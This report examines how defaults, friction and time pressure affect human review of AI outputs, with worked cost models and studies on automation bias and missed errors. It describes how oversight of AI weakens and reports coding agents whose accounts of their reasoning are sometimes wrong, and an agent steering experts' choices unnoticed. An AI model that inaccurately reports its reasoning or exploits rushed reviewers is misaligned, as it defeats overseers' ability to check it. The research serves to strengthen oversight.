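# Choice architecture and default settings for keeping human oversight of AI working under time pressure

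## Human review of AI output and the setting in which it happens

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. Much of it consists of review, in which a person, the reviewer, looks at what the system has produced or is about to do and approves, corrects, rejects or stops it. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted letter to a patient is a reviewer, and so is a programmer who decides whether an AI coding tool may run a command. Some organisations review by choice, and others because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

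In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm, so having a person present is not enough. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Reviewers also tend to stop checking when they are in a hurry or when the output is usually right. One response is to change the setting in which they work: what happens if the reviewer does nothing, how much effort each option takes, and what the reviewer gains or loses by looking closely.

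### Approval, veto and audit

Review can come before an action, during it or after it. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives an everyday example of each.

In some settings, a person must approve an action before it happens. For example, an AI system reads an application for social benefits, compares the documents with other records and drafts a decision. An official then checks the draft and signs it. Nothing reaches the applicant until the official acts. This report calls this arrangement "hold by default".

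In some settings, a person can veto an AI system's decisions while it runs. For example, a bank's system blocks suspicious transactions automatically, and an analyst monitoring it can reverse a block. The system executes by default, meaning its decisions take effect unless somebody stops them.

Human review can take the form of an audit after the AI system has been used. For example, a public authority uses an AI system to rank sites for inspection, and officials later examine the results and can change the rules or suspend the system. The audit comes too late for the cases already handled but can protect later ones.

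Specialists often call these arrangements human in the loop, human on the loop, and human in command or over the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical weakness of each. Approval gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. A veto depends on vigilance, which fades. Audits of overall performance can handle large volumes but reveal harm to individuals late.

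Many organisations mix the forms. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a range of arrangements for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. At one end, a person approves every action, and at the other, the agent works alone and people may audit its actions later. In between, the agent asks for approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

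People who have the right to veto an AI's actions may not watch closely enough to use it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents. The developers could watch an agent work and interrupt it, but they rarely did, and when they looked at its activity log they mostly skimmed. They put far more effort into planning beforehand and checking the finished code. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large technology company, so the interviews are not evidence of how common this habit is.

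### What counts as the setting

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented, which affects what people choose without taking any option away. The idea comes from behavioural science and became widely known through *Nudge*, a 2008 book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A review screen with a large "approve" button and a "reject" option inside a menu has a choice architecture, whether or not anyone planned it. Reviewers can still choose either option, but rejecting takes more work.

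A default is what happens if a person takes no action. An employer who enrols staff in a savings plan unless they opt out has set a default, and so has a software company whose agent proceeds when nobody answers its request.

Friction is extra time or effort that a designer deliberately attaches to an action. Designers usually try to remove it, but *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) collects cases where it helps, such as waiting periods before a purchase and a prompt on the social network X to read an article before sharing it. The paper separates friction that restrains an impulse from friction that interrupts autopilot. Careless review looks more like autopilot, because a reviewer who has approved forty similar items may no longer be reading them. The paper classifies examples but does not test experimentally whether friction improves review.

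Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own checking. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI-suggested classifications. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with more experience. Good past performance makes the problem worse. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry, describes automation bias as over-trust in a system that has been reliable so far. People who review a system that is right 99% of the time get little practice in finding errors and have good reason not to expect any.

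Changing the setting differs from two more familiar remedies, training the reviewer and improving the AI. For the benefits official, training might be a course on the mistakes the system tends to make, and a better AI would misread fewer payslips. A change of setting would prevent the software from issuing a decision until the official had opened the payslip, without changing what the official knows or how often the AI errs. These categories sometimes overlap. For example, a confidence score beside each draft is a technical feature, but its position on the screen is choice architecture.

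Two familiar remedies, training and confidence scores, both seem to help reviewers inconsistently, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). This is a reason to try changing the setting as well, but it isn't evidence that changing the setting works better. A good setting also can't make up for a bad system. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises EU institutions not to put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

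A designer or manager who wants to change the setting has three levers:

- Defaults determine what happens to an output when the reviewer does nothing.
- Friction makes it slower or harder to approve an output or to skip the review.
- Costs and rewards change what the reviewer gains or loses by checking.

The setting can also make human review less effective. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many let notices through without proper review, partly because their performance targets put the number of notices ahead of accuracy.

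### How to tell whether review works

Four measures matter most. The approval rate is the share of outputs that the reviewer approves. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that the reviewer stops. False rejections are correct or harmless outputs that the reviewer stops. Time spent is how long the reviewer spends on each output.

Organisations can read the approval rate straight from their records, but they can learn little from it alone. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and two reviewers each examine all 1,000.

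| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs approved | 970 | 970 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 18 | 2 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 980) | 12 | 28 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 2 | 18 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| False rejections, as a share of right outputs | 1.2% | 2.9% |

A manager who saw only the approval rate could not tell A from B, yet B lets through nine times as many errors. Rejecting 30 outputs at random would catch 0.6 of the 20 errors on average, so B does only a little better than chance.

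Overall accuracy is also misleading, because errors are rare. A makes the right decision on 986 outputs and B on 954, but a person who approved everything without reading it would be right on 980, more than B. B stops 2 wrong outputs but rejects 28 correct ones, so B's review is worthwhile only if a wrong output does more than 14 times the damage of a false rejection, before counting B's wages.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, but that rate alone doesn't show how well people catch dangerous commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a separate test in which testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted for them.

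One proposed check compares how often the reviewer overrides the system with how often the system errs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This check catches reviewers who approve everything, but it misses less obvious failures. Two reviewers who each reject 3% of outputs from a system that errs 2% of the time would both pass, even if only one reviewed them carefully. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly notes that high correction rates do not prove good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

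Even the catch rate needs company. A reviewer can raise it by getting better at spotting errors or just by rejecting more. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to human oversight, keeps the two apart. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study with AI systems in the reviewer's role, explains the terms. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer tells flawed work from sound work. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before rejecting. In the theory's simplest version,

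d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate),

where the false rejection rate is the share of right outputs rejected, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. Reviewer A has a d′ of about 3.5 and reviewer B about 0.6. If B became more suspicious without becoming any more perceptive, B could reach a catch rate of 50%, but would then reject roughly 260 of the 980 right outputs. An experiment that reports a higher catch rate and leaves out false rejections may have found nothing more than this.

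The catch rate is also harder to obtain than the approval rate. Ordinary records list the outputs that the reviewer rejected, but errors the reviewer missed look like correct approvals until somebody finds them. To estimate the catch rate, an organisation can have other people recheck a sample, or it can plant known errors in the queue and see whether the reviewer stops them. The EDPS checklist includes both methods and gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. In the case of A and B, a random 10% sample would contain about two wrong outputs, far too few to estimate a catch rate. An organisation can plant as many errors as it wants, but they test only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a wider dilemma, in which checklists are simple but may be ineffective,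 while testing real people at real tasks takes a lot of resources.

Time spent on review is most useful as a lower limit, because no real review can have taken place if the time per item is shorter than a competent person needs to read it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. That left under 15 seconds per answer for anyone who tried to read them all. Many did try, and found the approach ineffective and frustrating.

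*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* includes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients' messages. Physicians with access to AI drafts spent significantly more time reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer replies. The extra reading time is hard to interpret, because the physicians may have been checking the drafts carefully or may simply have had more text to read.

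### Engagement and detection

Time spent, documents opened and questions asked are signs of engagement, meaning that the person is looking and thinking. Detection, which means finding the error, can be measured only by the catch rate, read together with false rejections.

Reviewers need motivation as well as the ability to find and correct mistakes. Faas and colleagues treat motivation as a separate requirement because long spells of monitoring can be monotonous and remote from the work that experts trained for. Boredom will make reviewers miss errors they would otherwise catch, but they can also miss errors when alert. Gaube and colleagues' account of monitoring helps explain why. Reviewers must have access to evidence of the problem, notice it and interpret it correctly, and paying attention helps mainly with noticing.

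Suppose the benefits software makes the official wait 30 seconds before signing, and the official uses the time to read the draft twice. If the AI took the applicant's income from the wrong year's payslip and the screen shows only the finished draft, the text will look just as sound on a second reading. The wait has increased engagement but not detection. Showing the payslip beside the draft could increase detection, provided the official looks at it and knows which year applies.

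For the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, an agent's written account of its reasoning does not always match what it did. One developer estimated that the agent was confidently wrong about its reasons a tenth of the time. Even a reviewer who studies the account carefully is therefore relying on a document that may be wrong.

Material that invites thought, such as an explanation, can even make decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients, some with AI recommendations and explanations. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often.

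## How time pressure changes a reviewer's decision to check

A reviewer who can find an error may still decide that looking for it takes too long. The source of the time pressure affects that decision, because a deadline, a long queue and an interruption leave the reviewer with different options.

### Deadlines, queues and interruptions

A deadline limits how long a reviewer can spend on each decision. Passport officers, for example, may have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*). If a proper check takes 90 seconds, an officer who keeps to the target cannot complete it.

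A queue creates pressure when it holds more work than the available hours allow. If the benefits official has 80 drafts to sign in four hours, each gets three minutes on average, but the official can spend ten minutes on a difficult draft by hurrying through others. Much real time pressure is of this kind. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, points out that clinical time pressure typically comes from the number of cases and not from a countdown. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) notes that the pressure on airport luggage screeners varies with the volume of traffic.

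An interruption is a review request that arrives while the reviewer is busy with something else. A programmer whose coding agent asks to run a command may have only that one request to answer and no deadline. Answering it carefully still means stopping partway through a thought and having to return to it later.

The evidence on interruptions comes from computer security. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied security messages that interrupt people during another task. Security Magazine reports that 79% of participants ignored the messages while watching a video, and 87% while transferring a confirmation code. People paid most attention between tasks, such as after a video or while a page loaded, according to BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*. The percentages may not apply to AI review, but changing the timing of requests could still help.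 Software could hold a request until the programmer is between tasks, although the agent would then have to wait.

### A simple model of the decision

A reviewer can stop checking on a busy day without becoming lazier or trusting the AI more. The following expected-cost model shows how. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The reviewer checks an output when

q × d × L > v × t,

where:

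- q is the chance, as the reviewer perceives it, that the output is wrong
- d is the chance that a check finds the error, if there is one
- L is the loss the reviewer bears if a wrong output passes
- v is the value of one minute of the reviewer's time
- t is the number of minutes a check takes.

The left side is what a check is worth to the reviewer, and the right side is the value of the time it takes. If q = 0.02, d = 0.5 and L = 500, a check is worth 5. When a check takes three minutes and a minute is worth 1, the time is worth 3, so the reviewer does the check. On a busier day a minute is worth 2 and the time is worth 6, so the reviewer approves the output unread, even though the AI is no better and the reviewer is no less skilled. The reviewer stops checking once a minute is worth more than about 1.67.

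A long queue raises v, because each minute spent on one draft leaves less time for the others. An interruption raises v if the reviewer's own work is urgent, and it adds to t the time needed to get back into that work. A deadline caps t, so a reviewer with one minute for a three-minute check can only do a shorter one, which will usually have a lower d.

Busy reviewers may choose a shorter check even without a deadline. Suppose a one-minute skim finds 25% of errors and is therefore worth 2.5. On the quiet day, the full check is better, with a net gain of 2 against 1.5 for the skim. On the busy day, the full check has a net loss of 1, while the skim still gains 0.5. The reviewer therefore still opens every draft but switches to skimming, and the catch rate falls from 50% to 25%.

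A more accurate AI also makes checking less worthwhile. If q falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the full check is worth only 0.5, and neither that nor the skim is worth doing, even on the quiet day.

L includes only the reviewer's own loss. If a wrong decision costs the applicant and the agency a total of 5,000, the same check is worth 50 to them, far more than it costs on the busy day. A reviewer can therefore have good reason to approve without reading, even when this is bad for everyone else.

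Haste may reduce the responsibility that reviewers feel, which is one part of L. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 military cadets and officers to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 70.8 on average when they had 4 seconds and 73.3 when they had 15. AI advice made a larger difference, with average ratings of 69.1 with it and 75.2 without. These are small changes in felt responsibility, and the only effect they report on the decisions came from the type of scenario.

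Designers and managers can change the terms of the model. On the busy day, when a check is worth 5 and costs 6, any one of the following changes would make the reviewer check again.

| Change to the setting | What changes in the model | Worth of a check | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software imposes a one-minute wait before approval, which the reviewer can use for checking | The extra time for a check falls from 3 minutes to 2 | 5 | 4 |
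| The screen shows the evidence beside the draft, so a check takes 2 minutes | t falls | 5 | 4 |
| The reviewer loses more if an error passes | L rises from 500 to 700 | 7 | 6 |
| The manager relaxes an hourly target | v falls from 2 to 1.5 | 5 | 4.5 |

The wait works only if the reviewer cannot spend it on other tasks. Showing the evidence may also raise d.

Defaults matter when the reviewer neither checks nor approves an output. A wrong output then causes the loss if the system executes by default, but only a delay if it holds. The less time reviewers have, the more outputs will follow the default. Holding by default may also raise L, because reviewers have to put their name on each approval.

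Other research supports the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. *Deciding Fast and Slow*, discussed below, draws on a theory that people who start from a suggestion stop adjusting it early because they rationally trade some accuracy for time. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises work in which explanations kept people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only when the explanations made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. In the model's terms, such an explanation would lower t or raise d. A long explanation would raise t if it added to what the reviewer had to read.

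The model leaves out habit. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues gave 159 people logic puzzles in five-minute blocks, alternately with and without a timer. Once participants had worked under time pressure, their behaviour stayed fairly stable after the timer disappeared. Under the model, they would have resumed checking as soon as v fell.

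The model also doesn't explain where the reviewer's estimate of q comes from, and that estimate can be badly wrong. It leaves out professional duty too. A doctor may check every letter because they consider it part of the job, however much the minute is worth. One could count guilt about not checking as part of L, but if L can include any motive, the model no longer predicts much.

### Experiments with hurried people

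According to *Offloading Score* (2026), there is robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. The paper uses this effect to test a new measure of reliance on AI, giving 20 people one hour and another 20 people four hours for coding tasks. But relying more on an AI system doesn't necessarily mean missing more of its errors, because the outputs a hurried person accepts may be correct.

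More time can help people reject wrong outputs if they know enough to see what is wrong. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 online workers were shown an AI's predictions of whether students would pass a class and made their own. The experimenters reversed the AI's correct prediction in eight cases where they expected participants to be able to question the error. Participants rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other 28 cases, the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, but participants disagreed with it only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time seems to have helped little when people knew no more than the AI.

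The same participants also had reason to underestimate the risk. The experimenters had told them the AI was 85% accurate, but the predictions they saw in the test were right only 58% of the time.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants did this first without AI, then again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

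The researchers counted a case as automation bias if the expert had been right alone but went wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An estimate was right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. The errors in these cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it.

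The difference in severity is weak evidence because each average rests on 19 cases that varied widely, and Rosbach and colleagues report the comparison only descriptively. The evidence on reliance is stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (fully adopting its estimate), participants averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference. Time pressure moved the experts closer to the AI's estimate, but it did not clearly increase how often the AI led them across the threshold.

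The 7% is a share of all AI-assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and the expert had initially been right, the chance that the expert gave way must have been higher than 7%.

Hua and colleagues found a similar pattern with faces. They asked 129 members of the public whether two photographs, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, were of the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Their average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, and it rose most when they had seen the photographs for only 2 seconds.

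When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict reduced participants' accuracy relative to their first answers by 44.4% with 2 seconds of viewing, 45.3% with 5 seconds and 31.1% with 10 seconds. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each limit, so the experiment can't rule out that haste makes people accept more errors. An earlier version with an easier set of faces showed the expected pattern, but it wasn't significant either.

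Haste could lower the catch rate by making reviewers search less thoroughly. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images they uncovered piece by piece with a mouse. Those with 5 seconds per image were right 83.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for those with 10 seconds. Most of the difference came from missed weapons. On images without a weapon, the hurried group also uncovered less of the image before deciding, much like the reviewer in the model who switches to skimming.

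Giving people more information about the AI's advice does not necessarily protect them from the effects of time pressure, and the information itself takes time to read. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) had participants accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants judged the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Greater transparency improved their judgement overall but did not remove the harm from time pressure.

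### Why the results differ

An accurate AI system can improve hurried people's decisions on average even as they become less likely to catch its errors. Suppose a system is right on 950 of 1,000 outputs. An unhurried reviewer catches 30 of the 50 errors but wrongly rejects 40 correct outputs, and so is right on 940. A hurried reviewer who accepts everything is right on 950. Haste raises overall accuracy by one percentage point but cuts the share of errors caught from 60% to zero. Ignoring the extra time it takes, the unhurried review is still better if a missed error does more than 1.33 times as much harm as a false rejection.

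With a less accurate system, the hurried reviewer does worse on both measures. If the system is right on only 800 outputs, the hurried reviewer is also right on 800, while an unhurried reviewer who catches errors and rejects correct outputs at the same rates as before is right on about 886. Experiments can therefore support opposite conclusions about time pressure because their AI systems differ in accuracy.

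*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller (2009) in which time pressure improved people's performance with a highly reliable aid. With enough time, people tended to ignore the aid's advice and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it, and matched or beat the aid. In the 2021 luggage experiment, by contrast, the aid was right only 85% of the time, and people were slightly less accurate with it than without it.

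Time pressure also widens the accuracy gap between people and AI, which gives people more reason to accept its help. *The PERFORM Study* compared language models with trainee doctors on obstetrics and gynaecology cases. The trainees' accuracy fell from 73.2% without a time limit to 49.6% with one, while the models' fell from 76.9% to 67.5%. The trainees worked unaided, so the study does not measure how well hurried doctors would spot the models' mistakes.

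Writing under time pressure shows a similar reversal, though it is a different task from review. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay from a set of documents, as Fu explains in the University of Chicago's account of the experiment. With 10 minutes, those who could use a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but the trend reversed with 30 minutes.

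The results also depend on which part of the decision is short of time. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants had a limited time to answer a spatial or counting problem on their own, then a separate limited time to consider the AI's suggestion and give a final answer. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task.

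That result and the finding that hurried people lean on AI could both follow from people choosing whatever takes least effort, although they seem to contradict each other. People who have already answered can save time by keeping their answer instead of weighing the AI's suggestion, while people who see the AI's answer first can save time by accepting it. Rosbach and colleagues' experts saw the AI's estimate during the countdown, and they moved towards it. Swaroop and colleagues likewise found in a second experiment, with 316 people, that time pressure increased overreliance when the AI's advice came before the person's own answer.

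Participants in Hua and colleagues' study gave their own answers first, yet they changed them more often after the shortest viewing time. They had unlimited time for the final decision, but their first answers were less reliable and they could not look at the faces again. When the system was wrong, participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had been certain.

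Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, tested automated advice given before or after inspection in separate luggage-screening experiments, with 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. When the advice came first, time pressure reduced performance just as it did for people working without an aid. When it came afterwards, time pressure reduced performance only for people without an aid. Time pressure gave no overall benefit in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Late advice therefore helped hurried people avoid some of their own mistakes, but this doesn't show how many of the aid's mistakes they caught.

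Most of these experiments used a fixed time limit for each item, which tests only part of the expected-cost model. Participants in *Deciding Fast and Slow* could not move on until the time ran out, so deciding quickly saved them no time. In a queue, a quick approval frees time for other work, which is why v rises. Swaroop and colleagues came closer to a queue by asking people to treat as many imaginary patients as they could in a fixed session, but their timed group also had a clock on every puzzle. A direct test would lengthen the backlog and let reviewers divide their time as they chose.

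## Defaults: what happens when the reviewer does nothing

When a queue holds more work than a reviewer can finish, some outputs reach the deadline unreviewed, and the default determines what happens to them. Defaults also affect the outputs a reviewer does look at, because people tend to keep an option that is already in place, even when they could change it with one click.

Defaults have had some very large effects in studies of ordinary choices. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes two well-known examples. Among new employees, 86% joined a retirement plan when enrollment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. In an online experiment, 82% of people agreed to donate their organs when donation was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. Most people in the experiment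 were apparently willing to donate, but many of those whose default was "no" kept that default.

### Why people keep a default

*Nudge* and related research offer several reasons why people keep defaults, and *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* (2020) reduces them to three: effort, endorsement and the reference point. All three can apply at once.

Keeping the default takes no effort, while changing it takes clicks and, more importantly, thought. An official can accept an AI-drafted refusal of benefits without knowing the rules on income, but to change it, they have to work out what the right decision is.

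People may also read a default as advice. McKenzie and colleagues found that policymakers tend to set defaults that reveal their own preferences, and that people infer a recommendation from them. A reviewer who finds "approve" already selected may think the agency expects approval, even if a programmer picked the setting without much thought. Some defaults are advice, such as Kentucky's bail recommendations to judges.

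A default can also serve as a reference point. People compare the alternatives with it, and giving it up feels like losing something they already had. If an AI's draft awards an applicant £400 a month, cutting the award to £300 may feel to the official like taking £100 away. The same official might have entered £300 without hesitation if the box had been empty.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Making rejection as quick as approval should help if effort is the cause, but it will do little for a reviewer who believes the default is an instruction. In a meta-analysis of default studies, Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) found that the effect varied with endorsement and with the sense of already owning the default, but not with effort. This is weak evidence against effort as the cause, because the original experiments were not designed to separate the explanations, and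 the researchers judged afterwards which one applied to each study.

### Execute or hold when time runs out

Suppose an AI system produces 200 outputs in a day, of which 4 are wrong, and the reviewer reaches 150 before the deadline. The other 50 contain one error on average. If the system releases unreviewed outputs by default, 49 correct outputs go out on time along with the error. Holding them by default stops the error but delays the other 49.

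The number of errors that holding stops varies a good deal around the average. If the four errors fall at random among the 200 outputs, there is a 26% chance on a given day that the unreviewed 50 contain two or more of them, and a 31% chance that they contain none. When they contain none, holding delays 50 correct outputs without stopping any errors.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is compared with a delay. Holding is better when

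q × E > (1 − q) × D,

where q is the share of unreviewed outputs that are wrong, E is the total harm from a wrong output that takes effect, and D is the harm from delaying a correct one. With q = 0.02, an error must do more than 49 times as much harm as a delay. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the figure falls to 9, and if it is wrong 0.2% of the time, it rises to 499. A more accurate AI therefore weakens the case for holding, unless its rarer errors are also more serious. An agent that might delete a customer database passes the test easily, but a system that sorts internal emails into folders probably doesn't.

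The same system can need different defaults for different outputs. If benefit decisions wait for a reviewer, people due to lose benefits keep their income during the delay, but people due to start receiving them go without. If the bank that automatically blocks suspicious transactions held each block until an analyst approved it, the money could leave in the meantime. Designers therefore have to work out which state does less damage until someone reviews the decision, and it won't always be the one in which the AI does nothing.

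Holding outputs until someone reviews them only postpones the work. If 200 outputs arrive every day and the reviewer reaches 150, the backlog grows by 50 a day and stands at 250 after a five-day week. The organisation then has to find more reviewers, accept longer delays or release some outputs without review. If it releases unreviewed outputs whenever the backlog grows too large, without announcing it, its default is in effect to execute after a delay.

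### Consent, exception and the reflexive click

Engineers studied this choice long before modern AI, in research on supervisory control, where a person oversees a machine that does most of the work. They call hold by default "management by consent" and execute by default "management by exception". The two are adjacent on the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. At the lower level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the higher level, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out.

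Requiring consent before the automation acts is a safeguard only if the person notices what is wrong. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each scenario contained a conflict. Either the instructions had incompatible goals, or the automation was about to carry them out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

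These were pilots using flight automation, not people reviewing a language model's output, but the same failure would occur in any system that asks for consent. Holding an action by default protects against errors only when the reviewer does nothing, not when the reviewer reflexively clicks "approve".

In the 200-output example, suppose that a full check finds half of the errors and a skim finds a quarter, as in the expected-cost model.

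| What the reviewer does | Default | Errors approved by the reviewer | Errors released without review | Total errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 150 outputs fully | Execute | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Checks 150 outputs fully | Hold | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skims all 200 | Either | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Clicks "approve" on all 200 | Either | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If the reviewer works the same way under both defaults, holding cuts the errors from 2.5 to 1.5. But the default may change how the reviewer works. Held outputs pile up in the queue and applicants ring to ask where their decisions are, while outputs that took effect unread attract no such attention. A reviewer who starts skimming to clear the queue lets 3 errors through, more than if the system had executed by default and the reviewer had checked 150 outputs properly. The numbers are invented, but the risk of skimming is a reason for a manager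 to relax the target when introducing a hold.

### Answers that are already filled in

A default can determine what an output contains as well as what happens to it. The benefits software could leave the applicant's income field empty or fill it with the AI's reading of the payslip. Both designs hold the decision until an official signs it, but in the pre-filled version the AI's number stands unless the official changes it.

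Designers like pre-filling because it saves time and can prevent typing mistakes, but it also removes a step in which the official would have had to look at the payslip. The pathologists described earlier were swayed towards the AI's number even though they had to enter their own.

A person who gives an AI agent a task leaves many details unstated, and the agent has to choose them. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state, which lowers the price. The teacher confirms the price on the aquarium's website and approves the purchase, but then has to pay a surcharge at the door. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes would find none, because the price was correct for the task as the agent understood it.

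To see whether people question such choices, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 48 people to review data analyses. Participants stated their own belief about the answer before and after seeing the analyses. In one condition, they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had picked because its result was the highest or lowest among nine defensible analyses. In the other, they saw three or all nine side by side.

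Participants who saw only one analysis moved further towards its extreme result than those who also saw alternatives. Seeing alternatives reduced the weight on extreme results by 0.28, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the displayed result and 1 means adopting it completely. People also rarely came up with alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six participants named a specific variable or statistical model to change. Ten others wanted to change a variable or model but didn't say which.

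This experiment is direct evidence of how people review analyses offered as an AI's work, but the analyses came from a benchmark that people had made, and the participants were a convenience sample from a university. Participants spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing when they saw alternatives to a silent choice. In the expected-cost model, that adds 2.3 minutes to t, which a reviewer with three minutes per output can't spare. Showing three alternatives gave most of the benefit of showing nine, so a designer can keep the list short.

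An agent that also argues for its choices may be harder still to resist. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 50 professional analysts used the coding agent Claude Code to study whether an advice programme for farms worked, then recommended expanding or ending it. At four points in the analysis, they had to choose between two defensible methods. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, explains that a coin flip determined which method the agent would favour, and the agent then made an honest case for it. Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

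The agent in this study tried to persuade participants, so the results don't cleanly measure how often people leave a default alone. Some details do point to inaction. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the study, reports that the agent stated its view first in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But persuasion, or at least pressure, also played a part. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

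The choices along the way mattered more than the final one. The agent's assigned view on whether to expand or end the programme had no statistically significant effect on what participants recommended. Yet in an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer. A reviewer who reads only the conclusion would therefore see little sign of the agent's influence. Asking the participants would not have helped much, since only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

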